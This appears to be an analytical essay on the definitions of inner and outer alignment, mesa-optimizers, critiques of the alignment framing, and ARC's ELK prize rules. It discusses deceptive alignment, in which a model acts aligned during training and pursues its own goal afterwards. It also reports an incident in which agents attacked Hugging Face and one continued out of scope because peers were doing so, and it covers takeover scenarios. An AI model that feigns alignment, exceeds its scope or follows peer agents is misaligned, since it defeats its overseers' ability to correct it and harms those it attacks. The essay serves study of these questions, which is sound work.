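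Training is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that do well on the base objective. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that model a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective its own search uses the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Programmers choose the base objective, but no one chooses the mesa-objective, which is just one that happened to do well in training. The outer alignment problem is to close any gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close any gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

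The paper expresses the relation between the objectives as one search inside another. If the model finds the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) by its own standard, training selects the parameters

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here π_θ is the policy that a model with parameters θ selects, O_base and O_mesa are the two objectives, and E is an average over cases. The base objective affects the mesa-objective only through the policy's score on the training cases. If two mesa-objectives lead to equally good policies on those cases, the score favors neither. People tend to overlook this. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger warns against the "does-the-right-thing abstraction", the habit of thinking that a model trained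 to minimize a loss must be trying to minimize it.

### Where the paper is conditional

Hubinger and colleagues do not claim that every trained model has a mesa-objective. They write that whether a system optimizes for anything at all is a real question, and that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They say solving inner alignment may be unnecessary, because people might find a way to keep mesa-optimizers from arising. They consider solutions to both the inner and outer alignment problems necessary only if that fails.

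"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests several ways to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Developers could train many narrow systems instead of one general system, penalize models for long computations, or supply a hand-written search algorithm so that the network is less likely to learn its own. Each could prevent the harm, but none would solve inner alignment as defined, because none closes the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The paper treats preventing mesa-optimizers as a research question equal to aligning them, but the term "inner alignment" covers only aligning them.

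To explain why search might appear anyway, Hubinger and colleagues offer a small mathematical model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can tune the model's responses directly, or it can build a search of strength x into the model at a cost of f(x) bits. If the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour, training has to divide its tuning among all of them, whereas the model can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The optimization applied to each situation is then

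(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. Training can then produce at most 50 bits of search. Tuning alone gives each situation 100 bits if there are 10 situations, but only 10 bits if there are 100. Search alone gives each situation 50 bits in both cases, and it gives more than tuning once there are more than 20 situations.

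Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that its assumptions are questionable. Its conclusion depends most on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If a few learned rules work in most of them, the effective number of situations is much smaller, and tuning may remain the better use of training. The model gives a reason to take the search assumption seriously, but it cannot show that any particular system will satisfy that assumption.

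### Three separate assumptions

The definition of inner alignment assumes that the trained model searches internally and that it has an objective people can compare with the base objective. The split into outer and inner alignment also suggests pursuing safety by writing a good objective and then getting the model to adopt it. Someone can accept any one of these assumptions and reject the others.

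The need to compare the two objectives is easy to miss because in simple examples they are about the same things. A language model's loss depends on the probability the model gives to the true next word. If the model also had a goal for running a business, the loss would not assign values to different ways of running it, so the size of the gap between the two objectives would be undefined. Measuring the gap would first require extending the loss to cases it was never meant to cover.

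Even if a reward function gives an answer for every case, the reward it would have given in a situation that never came up in training had no influence on the model. One critic therefore considers it senseless to use this hypothetical reward to decide whether a failure was inner or outer. I think this goes too far, since the hypothetical reward can still show what the developers wanted, even though it doesn't explain how the model turned out. But the criticism does show that classifying a failure this way is a judgement people make afterwards, not a fact about the training process.

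### The arrow in the maze

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger illustrated the problem with a maze. Developers train a model on small mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, where there is always a green arrow. They then put the model in larger mazes, where the arrow is at a random place in the middle. The model may fail to navigate the maze, which is a failure of capability. It may go to the exit, as the developers want. Or it may navigate skilfully to the arrow, a kind of failure that researchers later called goal misgeneralization.

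Performance in training cannot show which of these will happen, because a model that heads for arrows and one that heads for exits take the same paths and earn the same rewards. The direct translator and the human simulator in ELK are hard to tell apart for the same reason. There are at least three ways to describe what went wrong with the model that goes to the arrow, and each suggests a different remedy.

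In the 2019 paper's terms, the model has the wrong mesa-objective: it searches through possible paths and gives the highest score to those that end at the arrow. One natural remedy is to look inside the network, find the search and check what it scores highly. Another is to study the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to produce some models more readily than others that perform equally well in training. If "go to the arrow" is a simpler rule than "go to the exit", a training method that favours simple rules will tend to produce a model that goes to the arrow.

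The developers could also say that their reward was ambiguous. Rewarding the model for reaching the exit or for reaching the arrow gives the same result on every training maze, so the training data never specified which one they meant. In that case they should change the mazes. If the arrow stands away from the exit in even one maze in a hundred, a model that follows arrows loses reward there, and training can correct it. This remedy is easy, but it works only for coincidences that somebody has noticed. For example, the exits might also have been on the outer wall in every maze, without anyone noticing. Hubinger adds that developers can't sample some changes beforehand, because the world keeps changing after training ends.

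Finally, the model may have no objective, only a habit. Steps towards green things were followed by a reward, so training strengthened whatever in the network produced those steps. This description focuses on what training strengthens and in what order. It suggests that developers might begin with mazes that have no arrows, so that the network learns to recognise exits before an easier cue is available. Only experiments can show whether this would work, but the idea is hard to think of using the other two descriptions, in which the reward is a statement of the goal and its timing plays little part.

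The descriptions also lead to different predictions. Suppose a wall blocks the direct way to the arrow, and the only open path first leads away from the arrow. A model that searches for paths to the arrow will take the detour, while a model with a habit of stepping towards green will get stuck at the wall.

The description in terms of a mesa-objective exposes a danger that the others leave out. A sufficiently capable model that wanted to reach arrows might work out that it was in training, and that training would change its goal if it went to an arrow in the wrong place. It would then go to the exits during training and to the arrows afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, an idea that makes little sense for a model that has only habits. Moving the arrow would not help against it, because the model would pass every such test, so the remedy of varying the mazes is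 sound only if deceptive alignment has not already occurred.

### Goals without a search

Some critics doubt that anyone can say what it would mean for a neural network to search. A trained network is a long series of multiplications and additions, with no agreed point at which applying rules becomes comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, writing that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists and that this would make it hard to decide whether a given model is one.

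Other critics think the definition picks out the wrong systems. A deep Q-network is a program that learns to play a video game by estimating the eventual score for each button it could press. It then presses the button with the highest estimate. It does not plan ahead, but people can predict its play well by treating it as trying to get a high score, even on unfamiliar screens, as long as its estimates remain accurate there. A program that does plan may be less predictable. If it searches using an internal model of the world, and that model is badly wrong in a new place, people who know what the program is looking for still won't be able to predict what it will do.

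If these examples are right, search is neither necessary for pursuing a goal nor sufficient for pursuing one reliably. The 2019 paper raises this possibility in a footnote. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that describing a system as an agent with a goal always fails in some situations, and that knowing the mechanism helps people see which ones. For example, someone who knows that a program plans with an internal model can expect problems where the model is wrong, which they couldn't predict from knowing only that the program behaves as if it had a goal. The co-author also questioned whether the Q-network is a counterexample, because choosing the highest of several estimates is a rudimentary kind of search.

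Hubinger gave a different defence on AXRP. He contrasted his definition with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it is reasonable to treat a thing as having goals if this helps predict what it does. Hubinger wanted to know how likely training is to produce a model that goes to the arrow. Behaviour in training cannot settle this, so the answer depends on inductive biases, which act on the model's internals. To estimate how strongly training favours optimizers, people need some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside. The host objected that training selects for behaviour and that people understand very little about neural networks' insides. Hubinger agreed with both points and said much of his research sought ways to train for internal properties.

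This is a good reason to study models that search, but a weak reason to limit the problem to them. An agent that habitually follows arrows also ends up in the wrong place. Under the 2019 definition, it has no mesa-objective, so it can be neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned, and its failure counts as a different problem.

The restriction may also have had a bad social effect. One researcher nominated the work for a retrospective review of important writing because it had started a needed conversation, but complained that it led people to ask "but what about mesa optimization" of any advance that did not address it, even one that was useful for other reasons. When pressed for examples, the researcher had none at hand and allowed that the effect might be imaginary. The complaint is therefore weak evidence that a well-known problem can crowd out work on others, although it describes how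 that could happen.

### Inner failures as outer failures

A year after the paper appeared, John Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that many of its standard examples were misclassified. He takes outer alignment to mean that any system that performs well in training will also perform well in use. Suppose training produces a model that behaves badly in use. If the model had the best possible score in training, the training set-up gave its highest score to a bad model, so outer alignment failed. If it did not, training failed to optimize fully. So if outer alignment holds, inner alignment can fail only through imperfect optimization.

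The model that follows arrows gets full reward in every training maze. By this argument, its failure is an outer alignment failure, and the developers should change the training mazes or use a network design that copes better with changes in the mazes. Wentworth's own examples come from evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment where human desires evolved, so wanting them could not reduce reproduction there, and he counts their use as an outer failure. Masturbation was always possible, and evolution still failed to remove it, so he counts it as an inner failure. In his view, inner alignment is mainly the problem of building training algorithms without weaknesses that a model could exploit.

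Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this makes nearly every problem an outer one, because no training environment matches the world exactly, and in most of the scenarios that worry people, an AI gains abilities it did not have in training. Hubinger said that his definition of outer alignment had never included the training environment. Under that definition, an objective is outer aligned if a model that was optimal for it, with unlimited data that covered the situations it meets in use, would be aligned. A reward for reaching the exit meets this definition, and the model that goes to the arrow is not optimal for that reward because it was trained on too few cases.

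Wentworth answered that the difficulty remains even with unlimited data, because it matters how often each case occurs. His example was a medical scan that does not contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer. Suppose, to add some numbers, that 30% of patients with such a scan have cancer in the training data and 60% do in the hospital that uses the model. The best single answer is then "no cancer" in training and "cancer" in the hospital, however many scans the model was trained on. Hubinger responded to the general point by saying that, at least for reinforcement learning, one can define the optimal policy relative to the environment the model will actually encounter.

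By the end of the exchange there were three definitions in use, and they classify the failure in the maze differently.

| Definition | A model that searches for the arrow | A model with a habit of following arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Inner alignment failure | Neither inner nor outer |
| Wentworth | Outer alignment failure | Outer alignment failure |
| Hubinger's broader definition | Inner alignment failure | Inner alignment failure |

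In the broader definition, inner alignment means that the model produced by training behaves well by the standard of the reward function. Hubinger said that the 2019 definitions were precise but too narrow, because they covered only optimizers, and that people, himself included, had since begun to use the terms more broadly. In hindsight, he would have kept "inner alignment" for the general problem and called the narrow one "mesa-alignment". Wentworth added a note to his essay accepting that the others' definitions divided the subject reasonably, though he still found the names misleading. He still held that mesa-optimizers are a problem in their own right only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm.

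Part of the dispute was therefore about words, but the choice of words affects what people try. Someone who calls the maze case an outer alignment problem will look at the training set-up, while someone who calls it inner alignment will look at the model. Either approach can give the developers the model they need, one that goes to the exit.

### Whether anyone needs a perfect objective

The assumption that safety comes from first writing a good objective drew the most far-reaching criticism. Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, describes the usual plan as writing a loss function that captures what people want very accurately, training an AI with it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He thinks that writing such a function and making an AI care only about it may each be harder than the whole of alignment.

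Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They write a function that grades each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from it, and they succeed in making the AI pursue high grades. In Turner's view, this AI does not care about diamonds, and it will look for a plan that fools the grader if that plan would score higher than one that makes diamonds. The SmartVault has the same weakness, because its search looks for videos that people rate highly. Turner is 95% confident that any such grading function gives high scores to some plans for irrelevant reasons. He points out that nobody has written a safe one for any real-world task, even for copying a single strawberry and then stopping. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no motive to fool the grader, so the grader would not need to be impossible to fool.

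Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws is not the trainer's final goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand. Similarly, developers could choose rewards for their effect on the network and stop asking whether an AI that maximized them would be safe.

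Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain has circuits that produce reward, but people do not grow up to maximize the activity of those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not seeking reward in any ordinary sense. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the soldier's loyalty is an inner alignment failure relative to his own reward circuits. Turner concludes that all the human values anyone has ever seen arose through such failures. He quotes Quintin Pope, whose ideas contributed to the essay, as saying that by trying to eliminate these failures, the field managed to "almost completely wall off that entire search space of possible solutions".

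A model whose values were good for people but did not match the base objective would keep everyone safe, yet it would not meet the 2019 definition of inner alignment. By the working test, that definition therefore favours a solution.

The evidence from people is weaker than the conclusion requires. Turner estimates its strength at about one bit, which doubles the odds. Someone who considered inner alignment failures and successes equally likely sources of human-compatible values would move from 50% to 67% in favour of failures. That shift is a reason to explore other approaches, but not nearly enough reason to abandon this one.

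Turner also replies to several objections from an imaginary defender of the split. The defender argues that developers control rewards far more directly than they control the values a model acquires, so it makes sense to put the goal where they can write it down. The defender also argues that AI may not need to acquire values as people do, just as aeroplanes do not need to flap their wings, and that using a loss function as a chisel requires knowing how training changes a network. Turner does not expect a precise theory of those changes in time, though he thinks even rough attempts at one have already produced insights. He accepts that rewarding wins is fine in chess, because the rules define exactly what a win is.

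Turner offers no finished alternative and says that a critic does not have to. He is right if his claim is only that the split contains an unnecessary assumption. But the title makes the stronger claim that the split turns one hard problem into two harder ones, and this requires an easier route to exist. When he wrote, nobody had shown that well-chosen rewards could shape the values of a very capable model, and nobody had written a perfect objective either.

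### Two errors that cancel

Another version of the maze shows that solving outer and inner alignment is not necessary for good behaviour. Suppose the developers want the model to reach the exit but mistakenly reward it for reaching the arrow, so outer alignment fails. In training the arrow is always at the exit, and the model happens to learn to go to exits. Its mesa-objective does not match the base objective, so inner alignment fails too. The model still goes to the exit every time in the larger mazes.

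Hubinger and colleagues could reply that this model is safe only by luck. They claim that if people cannot prevent mesa-optimizers, they need to solve both problems to *ensure* that the model is aligned. This reply works against the example but not against Turner's proposal, in which developers choose a reward that differs from the goal because they expect that reward to produce the right values. The paper's conditional wording does not address this proposal. It makes the argument depend on whether models search, but omits that the argument also depends on developers wanting the model to adopt its base objective.

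A human mind copied into a computer is another example. It would contain searches aimed at all kinds of goals, none of them the objective of any training process. Yet some people are probably ethical enough that others could safely trust a copy of their minds.

Solving both problems is not sufficient either, because a model with exactly the right objective could still cause a disaster if it had a false belief. One critic imagines an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because oxygen is corrosive and it has forgotten that humans need it. The usual answer is that this would be a failure of competence, not alignment. Hubinger gives this answer in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he says he aims for systems that are trying to do what people want. The critic responds that there is no unique way to divide a system's behaviour into beliefs and desires, which is also the difficulty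 behind Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

The search-based definition offers a way to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal that behavioural definitions lack. If people could find the search inside a model and read off its objective, they wouldn't have to infer either from behaviour. Nobody could inspect large models this way in 2019, and even a perfect inspection of the objective would not restore the oxygen. It would help assign the problem to the right researchers, which is useful as long as somebody is also working on competence.

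### The same names with new definitions

One proposal accepts these criticisms but keeps a two-step plan. It uses a function J that scores a whole policy π by what it would do in every situation, including those that never come up in training. Let J* be the highest possible score and ε a small margin. The first step, reward specification, is to find a J such that every policy with J(π) ≥ J* − ε is desirable. The second step, adequate policy learning, is to find a policy that scores at least J* − ε. If both steps succeed, the resulting policy is desirable by definition.

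The proposal does not mention a search or a goal inside the model. If J gives a low enough score to any policy that would cause a disaster in some situation, a deceptive model would fail the condition, and so would the incompetent one that removes the oxygen. But J has to score situations that have not happened, which requires a mathematical model of the world. If an AI could detect a difference between that mathematical model and reality, its policy might be harmless in the model but disastrous in reality.

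The proposer answers that the risk is limited by how much the mathematical model differs from reality. Suppose no event's probability in the model differs by more than one percentage point from its probability in reality. Then a policy that never causes a disaster in the model has at most a 1% chance of causing one in reality. One commenter thought building such an accurate model was hopeless. The proposer was more optimistic, and presented the plan as one possible way to divide up alignment, not a required one.

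Hubinger had meanwhile made a similar concession in his own definitions, which Turner quotes and which belong to a framework of "training stories". A training story describes the model that developers hope to get (the training goal) and explains why training should produce that model and not another (the training rationale). Hubinger now defines outer alignment as the problem of finding a loss function for which "a model that optimizes this loss" would be a desirable training goal, and inner alignment as the problem of finding a training rationale that leads to such a model. Developers with a different training goal can tell a different training story and need neither term. Turner recommends the framework even though he rejects the split between outer and inner alignment. Paul Christiano, whom Turner also quotes, had likewise said that he mostly used the two terms for one particular kind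 of strategy, and that in general nobody can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, still divides the subject into outer and inner alignment, but he now describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He describes inner alignment as the problem of "ensuring models don't generalize in misaligned ways", or of getting them to behave well for the right reasons. Neither description mentions search or a mesa-objective, so the agent that follows arrows out of habit now counts as an inner alignment failure.

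In this essay, search appears again, but as part of a forecast. Hubinger describes three ways inner alignment could become a serious problem, and at the start of 2024 he estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to misalignment from first training a model to predict text, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful character in the model. He gave the most, 20–25%, to reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a company, which might produce coherent agents that pursue lasting goals and pretend to be aligned. He considers this the closest to the worry of 2019, and says developers have not yet really met it. A reader can now reject the forecast about long tasks and still work on inner alignment.

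The new description also allows more solutions. Hubinger (2025) recommends, among other methods, training a model to have a well-defined good character. In one experiment he cites, researchers first gave a model documents about an invented type of AI with certain traits, then trained the model to show some of them. The model also acquired the other traits, although the training had not rewarded them. He hopes good traits might spread in the same way, so that developers could train the ones they can check and the model would acquire the rest. Traits that the base objective does not measure could be the solution to inner alignment under the 2025 definition, whereas under the 2019 definition they contribute nothing to solving it and might even count as part of the gap.

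Teaching materials have changed less. MIT's course outline *Week 3* defines inner alignment as a match between a model's real goals and its training objective. It lists mesa-optimization as one of several types of failure, so students no longer have to assume that models search. But taken literally, the definition still counts a model with good values as a failure if those values differ from its training objective.

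## What the phrase "the alignment problem" assumes

ELK and inner alignment were both introduced in long technical texts with definitions. The alignment problem, which includes them both, is usually stated in a single sentence: AI systems should act in accordance with human intentions or values. That sentence gives a goal but no setting, allowed methods or success test, so readers supply these themselves. Critics say that readers tend to assume that people have a stable set of values an AI could learn, that alignment is a property of one AI system, and that somebody can solve the problem permanently.

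It is unclear who coined the phrase. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion, a participant from MIRI recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the term in 2014, but another participant reports that Russell denied coining it. MIRI chose "alignment" over "value alignment" because it did not want people to equate learning human values with the whole problem. Many people did so anyway, so a problem statement can become tied to one solution even when the people who spread its name tried to prevent this.

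### Six problems with one name

Peli Grietzer (2024), in *The problem with the word "alignment"*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six different problems that people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own
- keeping an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at the tasks that users or designers specify
- making AI strengthen people's control over their own lives, not erode it
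- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them
- making the long-term effects of AI on society good.

A solution to one alignment problem need not solve another. When a commenter asked how preventing a takeover differs from protecting people's control over their lives, the reply was that an AI could keep everyone happy while leaving them no say in anything. That would be a disaster for human agency even if the AI never rebelled.

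Grietzer's main complaint is that people who use the word "alignment" can skip the argument for their choice of problem. For example, many machine learning researchers call it alignment work when they make a model more reliable at its tasks, while researchers who fear a takeover call the same work ordinary product development with a safety label. The two groups disagree about whether reliability on today's tasks makes a takeover less likely, and arguing over who may use the word does not settle that disagreement.

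Grietzer focuses mostly on one way of choosing, the "Berkeley Model of Alignment", named after work at a University of California research group in the late 2010s. The model divides advanced AI agents into those that have a human utility function and those that want to take over. If these are the only two kinds, teaching an AI human values is necessary to prevent a takeover and enough to make the future good.

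Grietzer rejects both halves of the model. People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want, so an AI might also behave well without a complete account of human values. And an AI could understand those values perfectly and not care about them. The model also assumes that the method for giving an AI a goal works equally well for every goal, and that the companies and markets around AI development have little effect on the result.

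The assumption about goals matters for a popular proposal to clarify the term "alignment". *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes splitting it into "aimability", getting an AI to do what somebody intends, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. If some goals are easy to specify with one training method and nearly impossible with another, engineers restrict the choice of goals when they choose a method, so aimability and goalcraft can't be separate jobs.

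A commenter suspected that Grietzer had misunderstood the Berkeley Model and was attacking a strawman. Grietzer does not name anyone who holds the whole model, and concedes that its assumptions no longer dominate technical research. The essay is more convincing about the six problems than about how many people reduce them to learning a utility function.

### Learning values that disagree and change

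The favoured solution is easiest to see in the standard method for training language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a reward, r, that predicts their choices. A common assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 60 of 100 people always prefer a blunt answer and the other 40 always prefer a gentle one. Training sets the difference between the two rewards at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. The method requires a single set of preferences, so it represents disagreement between people in the same way as indecision. A language model that then maximizes the reward will be blunt with everyone, including the 40 people who prefer a gentle answer.

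Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. This is weaker evidence about the whole field than it looks, because the team sampled only papers that cite at least one of four influential works, all about training on human preferences or feedback. Researchers who cite those works are likely to write about preferences. The result does suggest that people who use these methods seldom ask whether preferences are the right thing to learn.

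Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty into three parts: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up as the target changes. The AI may itself cause the change. If a system oversteps its limits and, partly as a result, people who use it every day become more willing to let it act without asking, the same behavior may meet the next year's standard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the concepts used to define the target can change too. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly, and later discover that a clear explanation may not accurately describe that reasoning.

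The standard sentence also mentions intentions, which seem easier to identify than values, since an assistant can book a train ticket without a theory of human values. But Großmann points out that people can reconstruct an intention after the event, so that almost any harm counts as unintended. He imagines an AI that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the AI did what its users wanted. If Transformers later caused great harm, a judge who looked only at results would have to call the AI misaligned. Großmann would set the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges a person by what was knowable at the time.

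The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, even if people still disagree about the values behind them. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but says it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That seems to be progress, since societies have more experience agreeing on procedures than on values. The proposal also shows that work on alignment doesn't have to assume shared values.

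### Aligned parts, misaligned whole

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the attack a "misalignment incident". Großmann reports that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. Developers could train agents to refuse to follow their peers, or prevent agents from seeing each other's actions. Either might have stopped this agent, but the word "misalignment" suggests that the fault is in the agent, and so suggests the first remedy.

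Großmann claims more generally that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one experiment he cites, researchers built organisations out of models trained to follow an ethical constitution. The organisations met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. He admits that neither this experiment nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were fully aligned. They are therefore evidence that today's safety training doesn't carry over to groups, but they don't show that full alignment would also fail to carry over.

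A model can also do what its designers asked and still cause harm because of the setting it is used in. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, police record only the crimes they see, and a model sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. If one district starts with a single extra record, it gets all the patrols and all the new records, and the other district's count never rises. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing that found such runaway loops even when patrols recorded crime accurately wherever they went. A police chief could break the loop and prevent the harm by sending some patrols at random, but this would not count as alignment if alignment is a property of the model.

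A defender can reply that alignment research aims to prevent catastrophes such as a takeover, and that other people can deal with patrols. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all the catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes can grow in a complex society. This is true, but it does not make every social harm the responsibility of alignment researchers. Dividing the work is harmless as long as somebody does the other part, but it becomes a problem when a government or company takes an aligned model as proof that the whole arrangement is safe.

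### What it would mean to have solved it

Großmann illustrates the third assumption with MIRI's statement that it wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He reads this as treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. The statement could also allow for continued checks after the problem is solved, just as airlines still inspect a type of aircraft after its maker solves the fault that grounded it. But even then, someone must be able to declare the problem solved before development resumes, and Großmann doubts that this point will come.

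His reasons are partly mathematical. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For sufficiently general programs, no procedure can decide every such question. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. His claim that alignment is not solvable therefore depends on taking "solve" to mean a general guarantee for open-ended use. This test is about as strict as ARC's worst-case standard, and a method that prevented every disaster without such a guarantee would fail it.

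He defends the strict test by pointing to scale. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, since a hundred rude emails are a nuisance but even one attack on a power grid might be too many.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix (2026) considers talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake, because alignment is a class of problems that arise to different degrees in different places. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to make it so. This makes alignment sound like one of Rittel and Webber's wicked problems. But LaCroix allows that a narrow system with a precise goal, such as the protein program AlphaFold, can come close to full alignment.

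### Principals and agents

LaCroix bases his own definition on economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. The manager may want something different from the shareholders, or may know things they can't check. In LaCroix's version, the principals are human and the agent is an AI. An alignment problem can arise if the AI's objective differs from what the principals really want, or if one side has information the other lacks.

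LaCroix then separates three sources of misalignment: objectives, information and principals. A predictive policing model has a faulty objective if it predicts arrests when the aim is to reduce crime. It has an information problem if residents and regulators cannot inspect it. It has a problem of principals if it serves the police department at the residents' expense. Better engineering may correct the objective, but it cannot decide whose interests should count. LaCroix therefore concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance. He wants audits, incident reports, public consultation and ways for affected people to contest decisions.

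This restatement no longer assumes one set of human values, but it does assume that someone can identify the principals. LaCroix counts both the people who build, use or profit from a system and the people it affects. Those affected don't fit the definition well, since a resident of an over-policed district, for example, has delegated nothing to the model. Limiting principals to people who delegate would exclude the resident, but if everyone affected counts, the comparison with shareholders and managers no longer explains much. Future generations are even harder to include because no one can consult them.

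The definition also barely covers goals that arise in training. LaCroix writes that an AI has no inherent values and that people program its objective, and he places inner alignment under information. The developers of the model that learned to follow arrows in the maze might have written the right reward and discovered exactly what the model was doing. Neither of LaCroix's two conditions would then hold, yet the model would still go to the arrow. The developers would know that they had to retrain it but would still need a method that works.

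Other restatements also favour a particular solution. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes to align whole systems of interacting agents through roles, incentives and observation, which assumes that somebody can set the rules for all of them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that aligning AI with human values means first aligning the economy with them. Under that definition, a training method that made AI safe within the present economy would not count as a complete solution.

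Großmann recommends resilience, which means monitoring what AI does to society, adapting institutions and assigning responsibility for harm. This assumes that most failures leave people able to notice and respond, which is reasonable for a flood of automated comments to a public agency but not for an AI takeover. The monitors also have to decide what counts as harm, which brings back the disagreement about values. Grietzer admits that the institute's focus on companies and governments also has a hidden assumption, because advanced AI can serve a corporation's profit motive only if the corporation has at least minimal control over it.

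### A narrower use of "solve"

Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) keeps the term "the alignment problem" but changes what counts as solving it. Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first, safety, is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is to gain access to most of the benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at almost any mental task. The problem is that pursuing the benefits can lead to a loss of control. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to stay safe.

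| | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? | Do they get the main benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not apply | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No | Perhaps, by other means |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This definition leaves out several assumptions that critics object to. It doesn't require the AI to share human values completely, so nobody has to identify all of them. It leaves the role of the AI's motives open, and developers may also rely on limiting what the AI can do. A solution also doesn't have to last forever or work for every more powerful system. Carlsmith expects that people with safe superintelligent help can use it to deal with the next generation of AI, and he thinks the field has put too much effort into trying to "solve the whole future" in advance.

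He still relies on intentions, but mostly in flagrant cases. If an AI's written instructions happened to imply that it should kill everyone in some situation its designers never considered, the designers would plainly have rejected this had they thought of it. Großmann's worry about reconstructed intentions has little force in such a case, but it has more in subtler ones, such as judging whether an AI persuaded someone or manipulated them.

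By the working test, Carlsmith's definition favours a solution. A treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligent agents would prevent a loss of control, but his definition would count it as avoiding the problem rather than solving it. He states this restriction and says avoidance should remain an option, but he concentrates on solving the problem because people may well build such agents soon. He also assumes it is good for people to know how to control AI, though he worries that controlling AI systems could be seriously wrong if they have moral status.

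Under Carlsmith's definition, one company could solve the problem while another company's AI had already escaped human control and was about to take over. He says that such a solution is not enough by itself to keep anyone safe, even in the near term. But a government that adopted both MIRI's rule and Carlsmith's definition could lift its ban as soon as the first company succeeded.

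## What the 2022 ELK prize rewarded

Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, under Carlsmith's definition or any other, but ARC has had to judge attempts at ELK. In January 2022, a few weeks after publishing its report, ARC offered cash prizes for new strategies, and by mid-February it had received almost 200. The contest is a single case with no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what ARC rewarded than of why people proposed what they did.

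### The rules

Under the terms ARC set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), entrants could win without solving ELK. To win $5,000, a training strategy had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that offered new counterexamples or clarified part of the problem. It awarded prizes at its own discretion and warned that the rules of the game were not fully precise.

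The contest's test was easier than the ELK report's, in which a single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy. In the contest, a strategy could win if breaking it took a new counterexample. But the basic test still didn't measure how likely a strategy was to work on a real model.

The test also became stricter as the contest went on. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle. ARC had already added counterexamples to ideas that four people proposed before the contest, and it paid each of them between $1,000 and $5,000.

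### Nine features of the hard case

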